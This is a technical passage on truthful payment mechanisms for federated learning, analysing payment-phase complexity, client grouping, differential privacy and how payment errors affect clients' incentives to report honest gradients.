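According to the theorem, the number of payment rounds per client falls as the federation grows, and the total for all clients stays below a constant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the payment phase has constant time complexity in the number of clients, while the whole algorithm has logarithmic complexity because of the more precise training. The result for the payment phase seems to imply that a federation of a million clients could compute its charges as quickly as one of a hundred.

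The explanation is that the tolerance is absolute, while the charges shrink in proportion to $1/K$. If $K$ exceeds

$$\frac{L_g(L_f+\theta\mu)^2}{2\mu^2\varepsilon},$$

every exact charge is below $\varepsilon$. The server can then skip the payment phase, charge everyone zero and still be within its tolerance.

For example, suppose half the clients prefer a high value and half a low one, and each client's preferred value is 10 away from the average of the others. All the clients then have the same charge. In the table, each payment round covers a tenth of the remaining distance and the server averages the gradients, so the only error is the stopping error.

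| Clients | Exact charge per client | Rounds per client for an error of at most 0.1 | Total rounds | Rounds per client for an error of at most 5 per cent | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 19 | 190 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 8 | 800 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15,000 |

With an absolute tolerance of 0.1, the total never exceeds about 1,100 rounds, whatever the size of the federation. But with 1,000 clients, the server collects nothing at this tolerance, even though the exact charges add up to about 50. Computing every charge to within 5 per cent takes 15 rounds per client, so the total number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of clients.

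The number of uploads grows even faster, because all the other clients take part in each round. With a hundred clients, running fifteen rounds for each takes 148,500 uploads, less than a fifth of the 792,000 needed for full leave-one-out runs of eighty rounds. A thousand clients would still need about 15 million.

Starting from the trained model saves more rounds in larger federations. If each run started at a distance of 10 from the leave-one-out model instead, reaching a 5 per cent error would take 37 rounds per client with ten clients, 58 with a hundred and 80 with a thousand. Charges are smaller in larger federations, so a run has to end closer to the leave-one-out model to reach the same percentage error. A run that starts from the trained model avoids the extra rounds because its starting distance shrinks along with the charge.

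The right kind of tolerance depends on what the payments are for. A client deciding whether to join compares its charge with the benefit of a better model, so an error that is tiny compared with that benefit won't change its decision. A server that relies on the charges for income, or wants clients to pay in proportion to the harm they cause, needs relative accuracy. It could get this by changing the stopping test to end a run when the upper limit on the missing part falls below, say, 5 per cent of the charge collected so far. The limit can overstate the missing part by a factor of up to $L_g/\mu$, so the run may last longer than necessary.

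The theorem also depends on equal weights. If a client has half the total weight, its charge stays substantial even in a very large federation, so the server can't skip the payment run for that client.

### From handwritten digits to neural networks

The 2021 comparison on images of handwritten digits, described earlier, had ten clients, 80 rounds of training and 20 payment rounds per client. Training took 800 uploads, and computing the payments took another 1,800, a quarter of the 7,200 that full leave-one-out runs would have needed. The comparison supports voluntary participation for clients with similar data, but it does not show how close the charges were to the exact ones. In the quadratic example, 20 rounds give 104 per cent of the exact charge if each round covers a tenth of the remaining distance, but only 56 per cent if each covers a fiftieth, so 20 rounds may not always be enough.

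More recent experiments have used neural networks, whose losses do not curve upwards everywhere. Chen and Wang added payments to the two tasks described earlier, using a convolutional network for the handwritten characters and a recurrent one for Shakespeare's plays. When the payments were large enough, clients did best by sending honest gradients. The payments also limited how much manipulation reduced accuracy. They depended on how abruptly each client's model parameters changed compared with its neighbours', not on the harm to others. Chen and Wang chose this rule partly to avoid the extra optimisations. Their results show that payments can work with neural networks, but do not test the method of adding up gradients.

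The line integral is valid for any smooth loss, but that method would run into several problems with neural networks. Developers rarely train a network until the clients' gradients cancel, so additional training would lower the others' loss whether or not client $k$ took part. The server would wrongly include this reduction in the charge. If the average loss were still falling by 0.001 per round, 20 payment rounds would add about 0.18 to every charge in a federation of ten clients and about 2 in a federation of a hundred, because the server divides by $p_k$.

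The server could correct for this by continuing to train with all the clients for the same number of rounds. It would subtract the fall in the others' loss during this common run from the fall during the run without client $k$, and the federation would then use the model from the common run. The server could use the same common run to compute every client's charge. But neither run is guaranteed to end at its best possible model, so some of the differences could be negative, as with independent training runs.

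Clients usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise causes another error. The server uses the same noisy gradient to take the step and to measure the slope, so the charge includes the square of the noise, which is always positive. If each client's gradient in the outlier example had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each round covered a tenth of the remaining distance, 20 rounds would add about 2 to the outlier's charge of 4.5. With a hundred clients, the noise would still add about 2, but the exact charge would be only 0.5. To fix this, clients can compute two gradients on separate batches in each payment round. The server can then use one to move the model and the other to calculate the charge, so that the noise averages out to zero.

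The stopping test is also less reliable with a neural network. A small gradient no longer guarantees that the missing part of the charge is small, because the payment model may have reached a plateau from which the loss could still fall a long way. The server also doesn't necessarily overcharge with each step, because the gradient at the start of a step understates the fall in loss if the loss gets steeper along the way.

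## Grouping clients and adding privacy noise

The payment phase needs a separate run for every client whose charge matters. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the clients into groups at random and run the payment phase once per group. They designed this for a version of their algorithm that protects clients' data with random noise. With noise, the number of rounds in each run no longer falls as the federation grows, so the server has to reduce the number of runs.

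### One payment run for a whole group

Suppose $K$ clients with equal weights form $L$ groups of nearly equal size. For each group $G$, the server trains a model $w^o_{-G}$ with only the clients outside it. Every member $k$ of the group then pays

$$P_k^{G}=\sum_{j\neq k}\big[F_j(w^o)-F_j(w^o_{-G})\big].$$

The sum still covers every client except $k$, including the other members of $k$'s group. The only change from the exact charge is that $w^o_{-G}$ replaces the leave-one-out model $w^o_{-k}$. Client $k$ influences neither model, so grouping preserves truthfulness, as the next section explains.

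If 100 clients are split into ten groups of ten and each run leaves out one group, 90 clients take part in each run. Ten runs of 20 rounds need 18,000 uploads, compared with 198,000 for a hundred runs of the same length that each leave out one client.

### How many groups the error bound requires

A grouped charge can never exceed the exact one. The difference between them is

$$P_k^{\mathrm{VCG}}-P_k^{G}=\sum_{j\neq k}\big[F_j(w^o_{-G})-F_j(w^o_{-k})\big],$$

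and this can't be negative because $w^o_{-k}$ is the best model for exactly these clients.

To limit the difference, consider the gradients at $w^o_{-G}$. Those of the clients outside the group cancel, which leaves only the gradients of client $k$'s partners. If the group has $m$ members, the sum of these gradients has length at most $(m-1)L_f$. The summed loss of the $K-1$ other clients has a curvature of at least $(K-1)\mu$, so the two models are at most

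$$\frac{(m-1)L_f}{(K-1)\mu}\le\frac{L_f}{\mu L}$$

apart. The curvature of the summed loss is also at most $(K-1)L_g$, so over this distance it can rise by no more than

$$\frac{(K-1)L_gL_f^2}{2\mu^2L^2}.$$

This is the published bound. (The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers only groups of up to $\sqrt K$ clients, but the argument above works for any size.) To keep the payment error below $\varepsilon$, the server needs

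$$L\ge\frac{L_f}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{L_g(K-1)}{2\varepsilon}}$$

groups, or one group per client if that is fewer. The number of groups is of order $\sqrt{K/\varepsilon}$, so a federation with four times as many clients needs only twice as many groups.

The theorem allows fewer groups than clients only when $K$ is larger than about $L_gL_f^2/(2\mu^2\varepsilon)$. At that size, the server could also stay within the tolerance by charging nobody, for the reason given in the last section. The case for grouping therefore rests on incentives rather than accuracy. If all charges were zero, clients could exaggerate without paying more, whereas a grouped charge, like the exact charge, rises with the harm a client does.

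### When the server ends up paying the clients

In the earlier example with ten clients, the tenth prefers 10, the other nine prefer 0 on average, and the exact charge is 4.5. If the tenth client shares a group with a client that prefers 9, the remaining eight must prefer −1.125 on average, which is the model they choose without the pair.

Training with everyone moves the model from −1.125 to 1, which leaves the eight clients worse off by 18.06 and the partner better off by 19.26. The tenth client's grouped charge is the difference, about −1.2, so the server pays the client that distorts the model most. The server also pays the partner 3.3. Exact charges would have collected 8.1 from the two together.

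This can happen even when clients have different preferences. With a partner that prefers $b$, the tenth client's charge is $4.5\,(1-b^2/64)$, so a partner at −9 leads to the same charge as one at 9. The charge is negative whenever the partner is more than 8 away from the average of the nine.

The totals for whole groups are worse. If all losses are quadratic with the same curvature, and $D$ is the distance between $w^o$ and $w^o_{-G}$, then a short calculation (not in the paper) shows that the charges of a group's $m$ members add up to

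$$D^2\Big[(K-m)-\frac{m(K-1)}{2}\Big].$$

This is positive for a single client, but it equals $-D^2$ for a pair and falls further as the group grows, so in such a federation the server can never make money from groups of two or more. With the hundred clients from the previous section, half preferring a high value and half a low one, the exact charges are 0.495 each and add up to about 50. With ten random groups of ten, the server would instead pay out about 446 on average.

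Zhang and colleagues claim only approximate budget balance for this version, but even if the error for each client is within the tolerance, the errors can add up to a large deficit. The server could recover the money with a flat entry fee, which would not affect honesty. But it would have to set the fee without knowing how much the clients disagree, and too high a fee would drive some of them away.

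### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Two techniques protect the data in the private version. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn about a single example from what a procedure releases. The procedure $M$ must be random, and for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $O$ of possible outputs, it must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\beta .$$

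A smaller $\alpha$ means more privacy. At $\alpha=0.1$, including one patient's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, apart from the small allowance $\beta$. (Most papers call these two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.) Algorithms usually meet the condition by adding enough noise to hide the effect of any one example. Every further release from the same data uses up more of the permitted privacy loss.

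*Secure aggregation* hides the individual updates from the server but lets it compute their sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The resulting updates look random, but the vectors cancel when the server adds the updates together. In an example from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), the sum reveals that at least one person has typed a certain word, but not who typed it.

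If a client drops out halfway, some masks won't cancel, so the clients also hold shares of one another's secrets from which the missing masks can be rebuilt. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the standard protocol tolerates the loss of a third of the clients and less than doubles the communication. Some of its overhead grows with the square of the number of participants. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that this limits one aggregation to hundreds of users in practice. Larger federations run several aggregations in parallel.

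Separate payment runs would undo this protection, because all $K$ runs start from the same trained model and each client's gradient is missing from exactly one of the first-round sums. The server could add these sums and divide by $K-1$ to get the total for all clients, then subtract any one sum to get the gradient of the client missing from that sum. With groups, the same arithmetic reveals only the combined gradient of each group.

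Secure aggregation also doesn't protect the finished model, which may still reveal something about its training data, so the private algorithm needs noise as well.

### The private algorithm

The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. **Training.** In each of $T_1$ rounds, the clients' weighted gradients go through secure aggregation. The server adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate of the sum and takes a step with the result.
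2. **Payment runs.** For each group, the server starts from the trained model and runs $T_2$ rounds in the same way with the clients outside the group. (The published pseudocode mistakenly adds up the gradients of the clients inside it.)
3. **Loss reports.** Every client reports how much its loss differs between the trained model and the group's comparison model.
4. **Charges.** For each member of the group, the server adds up the differences reported by all other clients and adds noise with variance $\sigma_P^2$.

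The version without noise calculated charges from gradients alone. With groups, this method would leave out the losses of client $k$'s partners, which count towards $k$'s charge even though the partners take no part in the payment run.

With equal weights, the two variances are

$$\sigma^2=\frac{16L_f^2\,(T_1+KT_2)\ln(1/\beta)}{K^2n_{\min}^2\alpha^2},\qquad \sigma_P^2=\frac{16K\ln(1/\beta)}{n_{\min}^2\alpha^2},$$

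where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples held by the smallest client. Replacing one example changes the averaged gradient by at most $2L_f/(Kn_{\min})$, so large federations and large data sets need less noise. More rounds require more noise in each, because every round releases another gradient.

The first formula counts $K$ payment runs, but grouping reduces the number to $L$. With 100 clients, ten groups, 80 training rounds and 20 payment rounds per run, the formula counts 2,080 releases, but only 280 occur. Using the correct count would reduce the variance by a factor of about seven.

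The noise on the charges is harder to reduce. One example affects the charges of all the other clients, so the variance grows with $K$ while the charges shrink. If 100 clients hold 1,000 examples each, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10^{-5}$, the noise on each charge has a standard deviation of 0.14. The formula assumes that the loss on any example varies by at most 1. Under this assumption, no exact charge in the quadratic example with one outlier could exceed 0.01. Each client would need about 136,000 examples to reduce the standard deviation to 0.001, a tenth of that bound.

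### Privacy, rounds and payment error

Zhang and colleagues limit the difference between the exact charge and the *expected* private charge to

$$A\,T_2+B\,C^{T_2}+\varepsilon .$$

The last term is the grouping error. The middle one is the stopping error, which starts at $B$ and shrinks by the factor $C$ in every round. The first comes from the noise in the payment run, and $A$ is proportional to the number of parameters and to $1/(n_{\min}\alpha)^2$. (The published formula for $A$ leaves out some of the clients' weights, so it shows how the error varies but not how large it is.)

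The noise term grows with the number of rounds because $\alpha$ applies to the procedure as a whole, so a server that plans more rounds must add more noise in each. Once the payment model is near its target, it fluctuates around the target instead of getting closer, and more noise makes these fluctuations larger.

The table shows the sum of the first two terms for $B=4.5$ and $C=0.81$, which correspond to the ten-client example when each round covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The values of $A$ are only illustrative. Each row has half the $\alpha$ of the row above and therefore four times the $A$.

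| Noise error per round ($A$) | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds | Best number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 22 |
| 0.04 | 1.77 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 15 |
| 0.16 | 2.37 | 2.15 | 3.27 | 6.40 | 8 |

With little noise, going from 10 rounds to 20 more than halves the error. With heavy noise, it raises the error by half. The best number of rounds is

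$$T_2=\frac{\ln\!\big(B\ln(1/C)/A\big)}{\ln(1/C)},$$

rounded to a whole number.

The server can therefore improve any two of privacy, speed and accuracy only by worsening the third. When $\alpha$ is very small, the server should run few rounds, and the charges will be inaccurate. Accurate charges require a larger $\alpha$. To make the charges almost exact, the server must give up most of the privacy, run many rounds and put every client in its own group. A smaller step size reduces the noise error per round, but the payment run then needs more rounds, and Zhang and colleagues find that the bound hardly changes.

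The bound is on the expected charge, so it does not include the noise that the server adds to the charges at the end, which averages to zero. A client that pays only once does not benefit from this averaging. The bound also excludes the noise from training, which tends to raise the charges because it makes the trained model worse for everyone.

### The 2021 tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the private algorithm with the same ten clients, handwritten digits and numbers of rounds as the version without noise. The clients' data were very similar, with a $\Delta$ of 0.05, and $\beta$ was 0.01.

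In one test, every client had its own group and only the privacy level $\alpha$ varied. Both the average payment error and its spread fell as $\alpha$ rose. When $\alpha$ was small, fewer payment rounds gave a smaller error, as the bound predicts. In another test, $\alpha$ was fixed at 0.1 and the number of groups varied. More groups reduced the error, but four were enough to keep it relatively small, and they required four payment runs instead of ten.

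This is weak evidence for using few groups in general. Clients with such similar data hardly affect one another's models, so leaving out two or three at a time makes little difference. The noise may also have hidden some of the grouping error. With about 1,000 images per client, the formula gives the noise on each charge a standard deviation of about 0.27.

The privacy guarantee was also weaker than one would expect from an $\alpha$ of 0.1. A procedure that published each image with 1 per cent probability would satisfy the definition with $\beta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0$, but it would expose about 100 of the 10,000 images.

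### Measuring contributions in private

More recent research has found the same conflict between hiding a participant's influence and paying according to it. In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) study scores for individual training examples. They changed one label in a small set of handwritten digits and recalculated every example's Shapley value. With three of the five estimation methods they tried, the largest change in a score was between 4.6 and 4.9 times the average score. With the simplest method, it was more than 100 times the average. Noise large enough to hide such a change would obscure most of the scores.

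The problem is more serious for phones with only a few dozen examples each. A hospital's charge depends on thousands of records, so a single record affects it much less.

Fu and colleagues also distinguish between publishing all the scores and telling each owner only its own. The formula for $\sigma_P^2$ covers the release of all $K$ charges. If each client saw only its own charge and didn't share it with the others, the server could divide this variance by $K$. In the example with 100 clients, the standard deviation would fall from 0.14 to 0.014, which is still more than the largest possible charge.

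Secure aggregation also prevents the server from calculating how the model would perform without a particular client's update. Only the client can subtract its own update from the total, so clients would have to report their own leave-one-out scores. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two alternatives for federations of organisations. *Fair-Private* averages the loss in performance when a client's update is removed from the total and the gain when it is the only update, but clients still report on themselves. *Everybody-Else* calculates each client's score from the other clients' reports. With either method, the server rescales the scores to add up to the full model's performance.

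In tests with nine clients on three sets of medical images and one of everyday objects, the rankings from both methods had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with those from an approximate Shapley value. The leave-one-out score had correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

Everybody-Else removes the most direct way to cheat, but because it rescales the scores, a client can still raise its own score by lowering the others'. In an example from the paper, three clients contribute 0, 1 and 2 units of value and receive scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25. If the second client reports half the differences it measured, the other two scores fall before rescaling but its own does not, so rescaling raises its score from 1 to 1.2. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower one another's scores and suggest medians or anomaly detection as a defence. In the same example, the client that contributes nothing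 still gets a quarter of the total when everyone reports honestly.

### Privacy as an incentive and as a cost

Noise can also replace payments. Under *joint differential privacy*, one participant's report has little effect on the results that the others receive, so there is little to gain from manipulating those results. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025), in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, apply this to electric car charging, where each owner receives an individual schedule. They prove that the gain from lying stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. They point out that ordinary differential privacy would not be enough, because it makes all inputs indistinguishable and so removes the reason to report honestly. Basic federated learning gives every client the same model, so there are no individual results and this distinction cannot apply. The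 noise also makes the solution less accurate, which Chen and Wang consider undesirable wherever accuracy matters.

In other recent mechanisms, the server compensates clients for their loss of privacy. *JSAM* (2026) combines client selection with payments that account for how much each client cares about privacy. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), clients choose a privacy level in each round and earn tokens based on that choice. They later need these tokens to obtain the updated model.

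The auction in *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) lets clients sell their privacy at a price they name. A neural network sets the payments by multiplying the bids by learned weights, so a client could raise its payment by bidding higher. Training penalises the network whenever a false bid would have paid a client better than an honest one. Like the learned adjustments in Fair-VCG, this penalty makes such cases rarer but does not guarantee that honest bidding is a client's best strategy.

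## Which errors and deviations damage incentives

An error in a client's payment can damage incentives if it depends on what the client sends. Grouping can turn a client's charge of 4.5 into a payment of 1.2 from the server without giving the client any reason to lie, because the client can't influence that error through what it sends. Stopping a payment run early can change the same charge by much less and still make exaggeration profitable, because the resulting error does depend on what the client sends.

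### Errors a client can and cannot influence

With equal weights, client $k$'s charge is

$$P_k=\sum_{j\neq k}F_j(w)-h_k ,$$

where $w$ is the trained model. The sum has to follow the others' losses as client $k$'s gradients move the model, because this is what makes the client bear the harm it does. The free term $h_k$ only sets the level of the charge, so an error that adds the same amount to it, whatever client $k$ sends, moves money and leaves incentives alone.

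The grouped charge contains an error of this kind. It compares the trained model with one trained without the whole group, and client $k$, as a member of the group, can't affect that second model. The noise that the private algorithm adds to each finished charge is also harmless. Even a risk-averse client does best by being honest, because honesty lowers its overall loss by the same amount whatever the noise is.

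When a payment run starts from the trained model, client $k$ has influenced the starting point even though it does not take part in the run. This makes no difference if the run reaches the leave-one-out model. But if the server stops early, the last payment model is still partway between the trained model and the leave-one-out model, so the client can move it by moving the trained model.

In the example where nine clients prefer 0 and the tenth prefers 10, an unfinished run collects a fixed fraction $c$ of the exact charge, whatever the trained model is. The tenth client then minimises its own loss plus $c$ times the harm to the others, which it does by multiplying its gradients by $1/c$. If the server collects half the exact charge, the client does best by doubling its gradients, and if the server collects twice the charge, by halving them. The table gives the results of this calculation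 for several ways of computing the charge.

| Computation of the charge | Charge if honest | Payment error | Best scaling factor | Gain from using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grouped with a client that prefers 9 | −1.20 | 5.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Each round covers a tenth of the distance, no limit on rounds | 4.74 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Each round covers a fiftieth, 20 rounds | 2.52 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
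| One round covers the whole distance | 9.00 | 4.50 | 0.5 | 2.13 |
| No charge | 0 | 4.50 | as large as possible | up to 40.5 |

The largest payment error in the table creates no incentive to lie, because it doesn't depend on the client's gradients. Small errors that do depend on them create a weaker incentive than their size suggests, because the overall loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A client overcharged by 5 per cent has an incentive to shrink its gradients by 5 per cent, but it gains only 0.01 by doing so.

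The server could make the stopping error harmless by starting each payment run from a model that client $k$ has never influenced, such as the initial model. This would take more rounds than starting from the trained model. The server would also need a way to measure how the other clients' losses differ between the trained model and the last payment model, since the run would no longer connect the two.

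*A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* recalls a result by Green and Laffont which, like Roberts's theorem, implies that Groves payments are essentially the only truthful ones when the outcome is efficient. So if an error can't be absorbed into the free term, some client will usually have a reason to exploit it.

### When the trained model is only approximately best

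Even exact charges can fail to preserve incentives if the trained model is not the best one for the clients' reports. Suppose two of ten clients prefer 10 and the other eight prefer 0, so the best model is 2. The server starts from 0, trains for one round, which covers half the distance, and stops at 1. It then charges each client exactly the harm its presence does to the others under this model.

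Each client's overall loss is now the total loss of all ten clients minus a constant. The total is 85 at the model the server reached and 80 at the best model, which is 2. Either of the clients that prefer 10 can move the model to 2 by tripling its gradients, which lowers its overall loss by 5. But if both do so, the model overshoots to 3, where the total is also 85. The best scaling factor for each client depends on what the other does, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

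Nisan and Ronen explain this behaviour in general. Even with an imperfect algorithm, the VCG formula ties a client's utility to total welfare, so the client's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome. Such lies can still make the outcome worse, because clients have to guess how the algorithm will respond and what everyone else will send, and they may guess wrong.

The exception is an algorithm that always finds the best outcome within a range fixed in advance. For example, an auctioneer could sell all the items as a single bundle to the highest bidder. This rule ignores almost every allocation, but it chooses the best of those it considers, so no bidder can improve the result by lying. With $n$ bidders, it achieves at least $1/n$ of the greatest possible welfare.

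Nisan and Ronen prove that the VCG formula is truthful in combinatorial auctions only if the algorithm chooses the best outcome in its range, apart from cases in which two allocations tie. With any range that leaves out some allocations, an item may fail to go to the only bidder who wants it. The consequence is worse in many cost-minimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest set of network links for a broadcast, where a truthful VCG-based mechanism must either find the optimum or sometimes produce results arbitrarily far from it.

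In federated learning, a server could fix the range by freezing every layer of a neural network except the last and training the last layer with regularised logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. If it also computes the leave-one-out models with the same frozen layers, the VCG formula applies to this restricted problem. A better network might exist outside the range, but no client could get the server to choose it by lying. Stopping gradient descent after a fixed number of rounds does not give this protection, because the clients' gradients determine which models the server can reach.

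Nisan and Ronen also propose a *second-chance mechanism* for algorithms without a fixed range. Alongside its honest report, each participant may submit an appeal, which is a rule for changing the reports before the algorithm runs again. The server keeps whichever outcome gives the greatest welfare according to the original reports. In the example above, a client that prefers 10 could send honest gradients with an appeal to triple them. The server would find the model at 2 and adopt it. A client that knows of a profitable lie can therefore have the server test it while still reporting honestly, although in federated learning each test would require another training run.

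### How a payment error becomes a possible gain

In the two-outlier example, imperfect training left the total loss 5 above its minimum, so no client could gain more than 5 from it. Payment errors add to this limit.

Let $w_{\text{hon}}$ be the trained model when client $k$ follows the algorithm and $w_{\text{dev}}$ the model when it deviates, while everyone else is honest. Suppose the server never overcharges an honest client by more than $\varepsilon$ and never undercharges a deviating one by more than $\varepsilon$, compared with the exact charge for the model it actually trained. With equal weights, the client's overall loss in the two cases satisfies

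$$J_{\text{hon}}\le\sum_j F_j(w_{\text{hon}})-h_k+\varepsilon ,\qquad J_{\text{dev}}\ge\sum_j F_j(w_{\text{dev}})-h_k-\varepsilon .$$

Subtracting removes $h_k$, along with any error in it that the client can't influence. Since no model has a lower global loss than $w^o$, what the client can gain by deviating is at most

$$J_{\text{hon}}-J_{\text{dev}}\le 2\varepsilon+K\big[F(w_{\text{hon}})-F(w^o)\big].$$

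An undercharge when the client is honest, or an overcharge when it deviates, only makes honesty more attractive.

The last term can be much smaller than the payment error that imperfect training causes. When training stops at 1.1 instead of 1 in the ten-client example, the outlier pays about 0.9 too much, but the total loss is 0.05 above its minimum, so the client can't gain more than 0.05. If training always stops within $\theta/K$ of the best model, the term is at most $L_g\theta^2/(2K)$ and shrinks as the federation grows.

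Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for clients that care about losses on new cases. They call a mechanism $(\tilde\varepsilon,\tilde\delta)$-*faithful* if, with probability at least $1-\tilde\delta$, a client that follows the algorithm has an expected overall loss at most $\tilde\varepsilon$ above the lowest it could reach by deviating, provided the others follow it. With equal weights, their value for Faithful Federated Learning is

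$$\tilde\varepsilon=2\varepsilon+\frac{2C}{K}\sum_j\frac1{n_j}+\frac{2KL_g}{\mu}\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L_g}\Big)^{T_1}\big[F(w_0)-F(w^o)\big],$$

where $T_1$ is the number of training rounds, $w_0$ is the initial model and $C$ is the constant from the bounds for joining and leaving, with $\delta=\tilde\delta$.

The middle term covers sampling error, and a larger federation does not reduce it unless each client also has more data. If every client has $n_k$ examples, the term is $2C/n_k$, twice the risk bound for a client that trains alone. For phones with a few dozen examples each, this guarantee is weak. But the term is only an upper limit, and a client would need to know something its data doesn't show to exploit sampling error. For example, a hospital that knows its records contain too few winter cases might do better by sending gradients that correct for this.

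How unusual a client's data are does not affect the bound, although it matters a great deal without charges. (One step of the proof treats the others' training losses as if they were losses on new cases, so the sampling term may be too small when the model overfits.)

The published bound for the private algorithm is looser than necessary because it counts the grouping error twice, as if a client could exploit it. This error is the same whether or not the client deviates, so it cancels in the subtraction. The bound also assumes too much, because the private algorithm runs a fixed number of payment rounds with no stopping test. That number must be large enough for any model that manipulation could produce, not just the one honest training produces.

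*A Faithful Distributed Implementation*, by Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, gets a simpler bound by omitting the free term. A coordinator announces prices, each participant chooses its best response, and the coordinator adjusts the prices until it can prove that the total cost is within $1/n$ of the minimum. Each participant then pays a tax equal to the others' reported costs at the outcome reached. A participant that follows the algorithm bears at most the minimum total cost plus $1/n$. One that deviates bears at least the minimum, so it can't gain more than $1/n$. This bound holds even for false reports that make the algorithm stop early, because the participant bears the total cost of whatever outcome results.

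Tanaka and colleagues call this *asymptotic incentive compatibility* because the possible gain vanishes as the tolerance shrinks. They also show why the final prices would be a poor substitute for the tax. In their example, two producers supply one unit between them, and each producer's cost is half the square of its output. If both take the price as given, each supplies half a unit and earns 0.125. A producer that anticipates its effect on the price supplies only a third of a unit, which raises the price and increases its profit to about 0.167.

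### What the stopping test prevents

The bound requires the server to charge deviating clients almost the full amount, however far they have moved the model. Enough payment rounds for honest clients may be far too few for deviating ones. Suppose one of 1,000 clients prefers 10 and the others prefer 0. Honest training gives a model of 0.01 and an exact charge of 0.05, so a charge of zero is within a tolerance of 0.1.

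If the server has committed to zero payment rounds, the client can multiply its gradients by 1,000 and move the model to 5. Its own loss falls from 49.9 to 12.5, and it pays nothing, although the exact charge for this model would be about 12,500. The payment error rises from 0.05 to about 12,500. The planned number of rounds, which Zhang and colleagues derive for honest training, does not reflect this increase.

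The stopping test detects the manipulated model immediately. The server may end a payment run only if $\frac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla F_{-k}\|^2$ is at most $p_k\varepsilon$, which is 0.0001 here. With honest training, the left-hand side is 0.00005, so the run needs no rounds. With the manipulated model, it is about 12.5. If each round covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the run continues for 56 rounds, after which the missing part of the charge is at most 0.1. The client has no reason to cause these extra rounds, so the server should rarely have to run them when clients are honest.

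If the server can see individual gradients, it can test all 1,000 clients with one round of gradients computed at the trained model, because every payment run starts from that model. For each client, the server adds up the other clients' gradients, so the client's own gradient doesn't affect its test.

A client can still exaggerate a little without paying. In this example, it can multiply its gradients by about 1.4 before the test fails. Doing so lowers its loss by 0.04, well within the permitted gain of $2\varepsilon=0.2$. To deter such small distortions, the server needs a tolerance below the exact charges, so it must run payment rounds even when everyone is honest.

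### False gradients in the payment phase

Clients can deviate in the payment phase as well as in training. A client's own charge doesn't deter this, because the gradients it sends in that phase affect only other clients' charges. Sending honest gradients is therefore a best response, but no better for the client than sending any others, and the faithfulness theorem holds for the payment phase only in this weak sense.

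A spiteful client can raise another client's payment so much that the other would have done better to stay away. In the outlier's payment run, suppose one of the nine majority clients sends gradients as if it preferred −9. The run then ends at −1 instead of 0, and the nine clients' reported losses fall by 18 instead of 4.5. The outlier pays 18 and has an overall loss of 58.5, compared with 50 if it had stayed away. If the outlier stays away next time, the client that misreported gets a model that suits it better, so it may be acting out of self-interest.

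Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, propose principles for having the participants do the calculations. Their solutions make the procedure an *ex post Nash equilibrium*, which means that following it is best for each participant if the others follow it, whatever anyone's private preferences are. One principle is to keep participants away from calculations that determine their own payments, as Faithful Federated Learning does. Another is to give the same calculation to several participants and compare the answers. This works when the participants share the inputs, but a client's gradient depends on data that only that client holds, so nobody else can recompute it.

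Tanaka and colleagues' tax needs no payment runs, but participants still have to report their costs, and each report affects only the taxes of others. *Gradient-based local formulations of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism for truthful minimization* (Angeli and Manfredi, 2023) uses gradients to reach the VCG outcome in the limit, with less communication and less disclosure of private information. It illustrates the method with vehicle coordination.

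### Comparing a client's gradients across runs

Angeli's later work with Tianyi Zhong addresses sabotage directly. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, participants care first about their own payoff, but also like to reduce everyone else's. The paper's basic mechanism, DeVCG, works as follows:

1. The participants carry out the usual $N+1$ optimisations themselves, over a network.
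2. At the end of each run, everyone submits an estimate of the solution, and a central authority takes the median in each coordinate.
3. The authority publishes the resulting outcomes, and the participants report how much each outcome would cost them.
4. The authority calculates each participant's VCG charge from these reports.

Anyone may decline to join, pay nothing and accept whatever outcome the rest choose. If everybody declines, each owes a large fine.

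DeVCG works if each participant uses the same cost function in every run, even a false one. Zhong and Angeli prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy up to a tolerance that vanishes as the runs get longer. If participants can switch functions between runs, the mechanism fails, because each can report an extremely low cost for the outcomes that leave others out, which makes the others' payments enormous. In the only stable arrangements of the resulting game, one participant joins and chooses the outcome, and everyone else stays out.

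The improved version, DeVCG-G, checks whether one convex function could have produced all the gradients a participant sends. The gradient of a convex function of one variable never falls as the variable rises. The saboteur in the earlier example sends a gradient of 1 at the trained model of 1 and later a gradient of 9.9 at a payment model of 0.9, so no convex function could have produced both.

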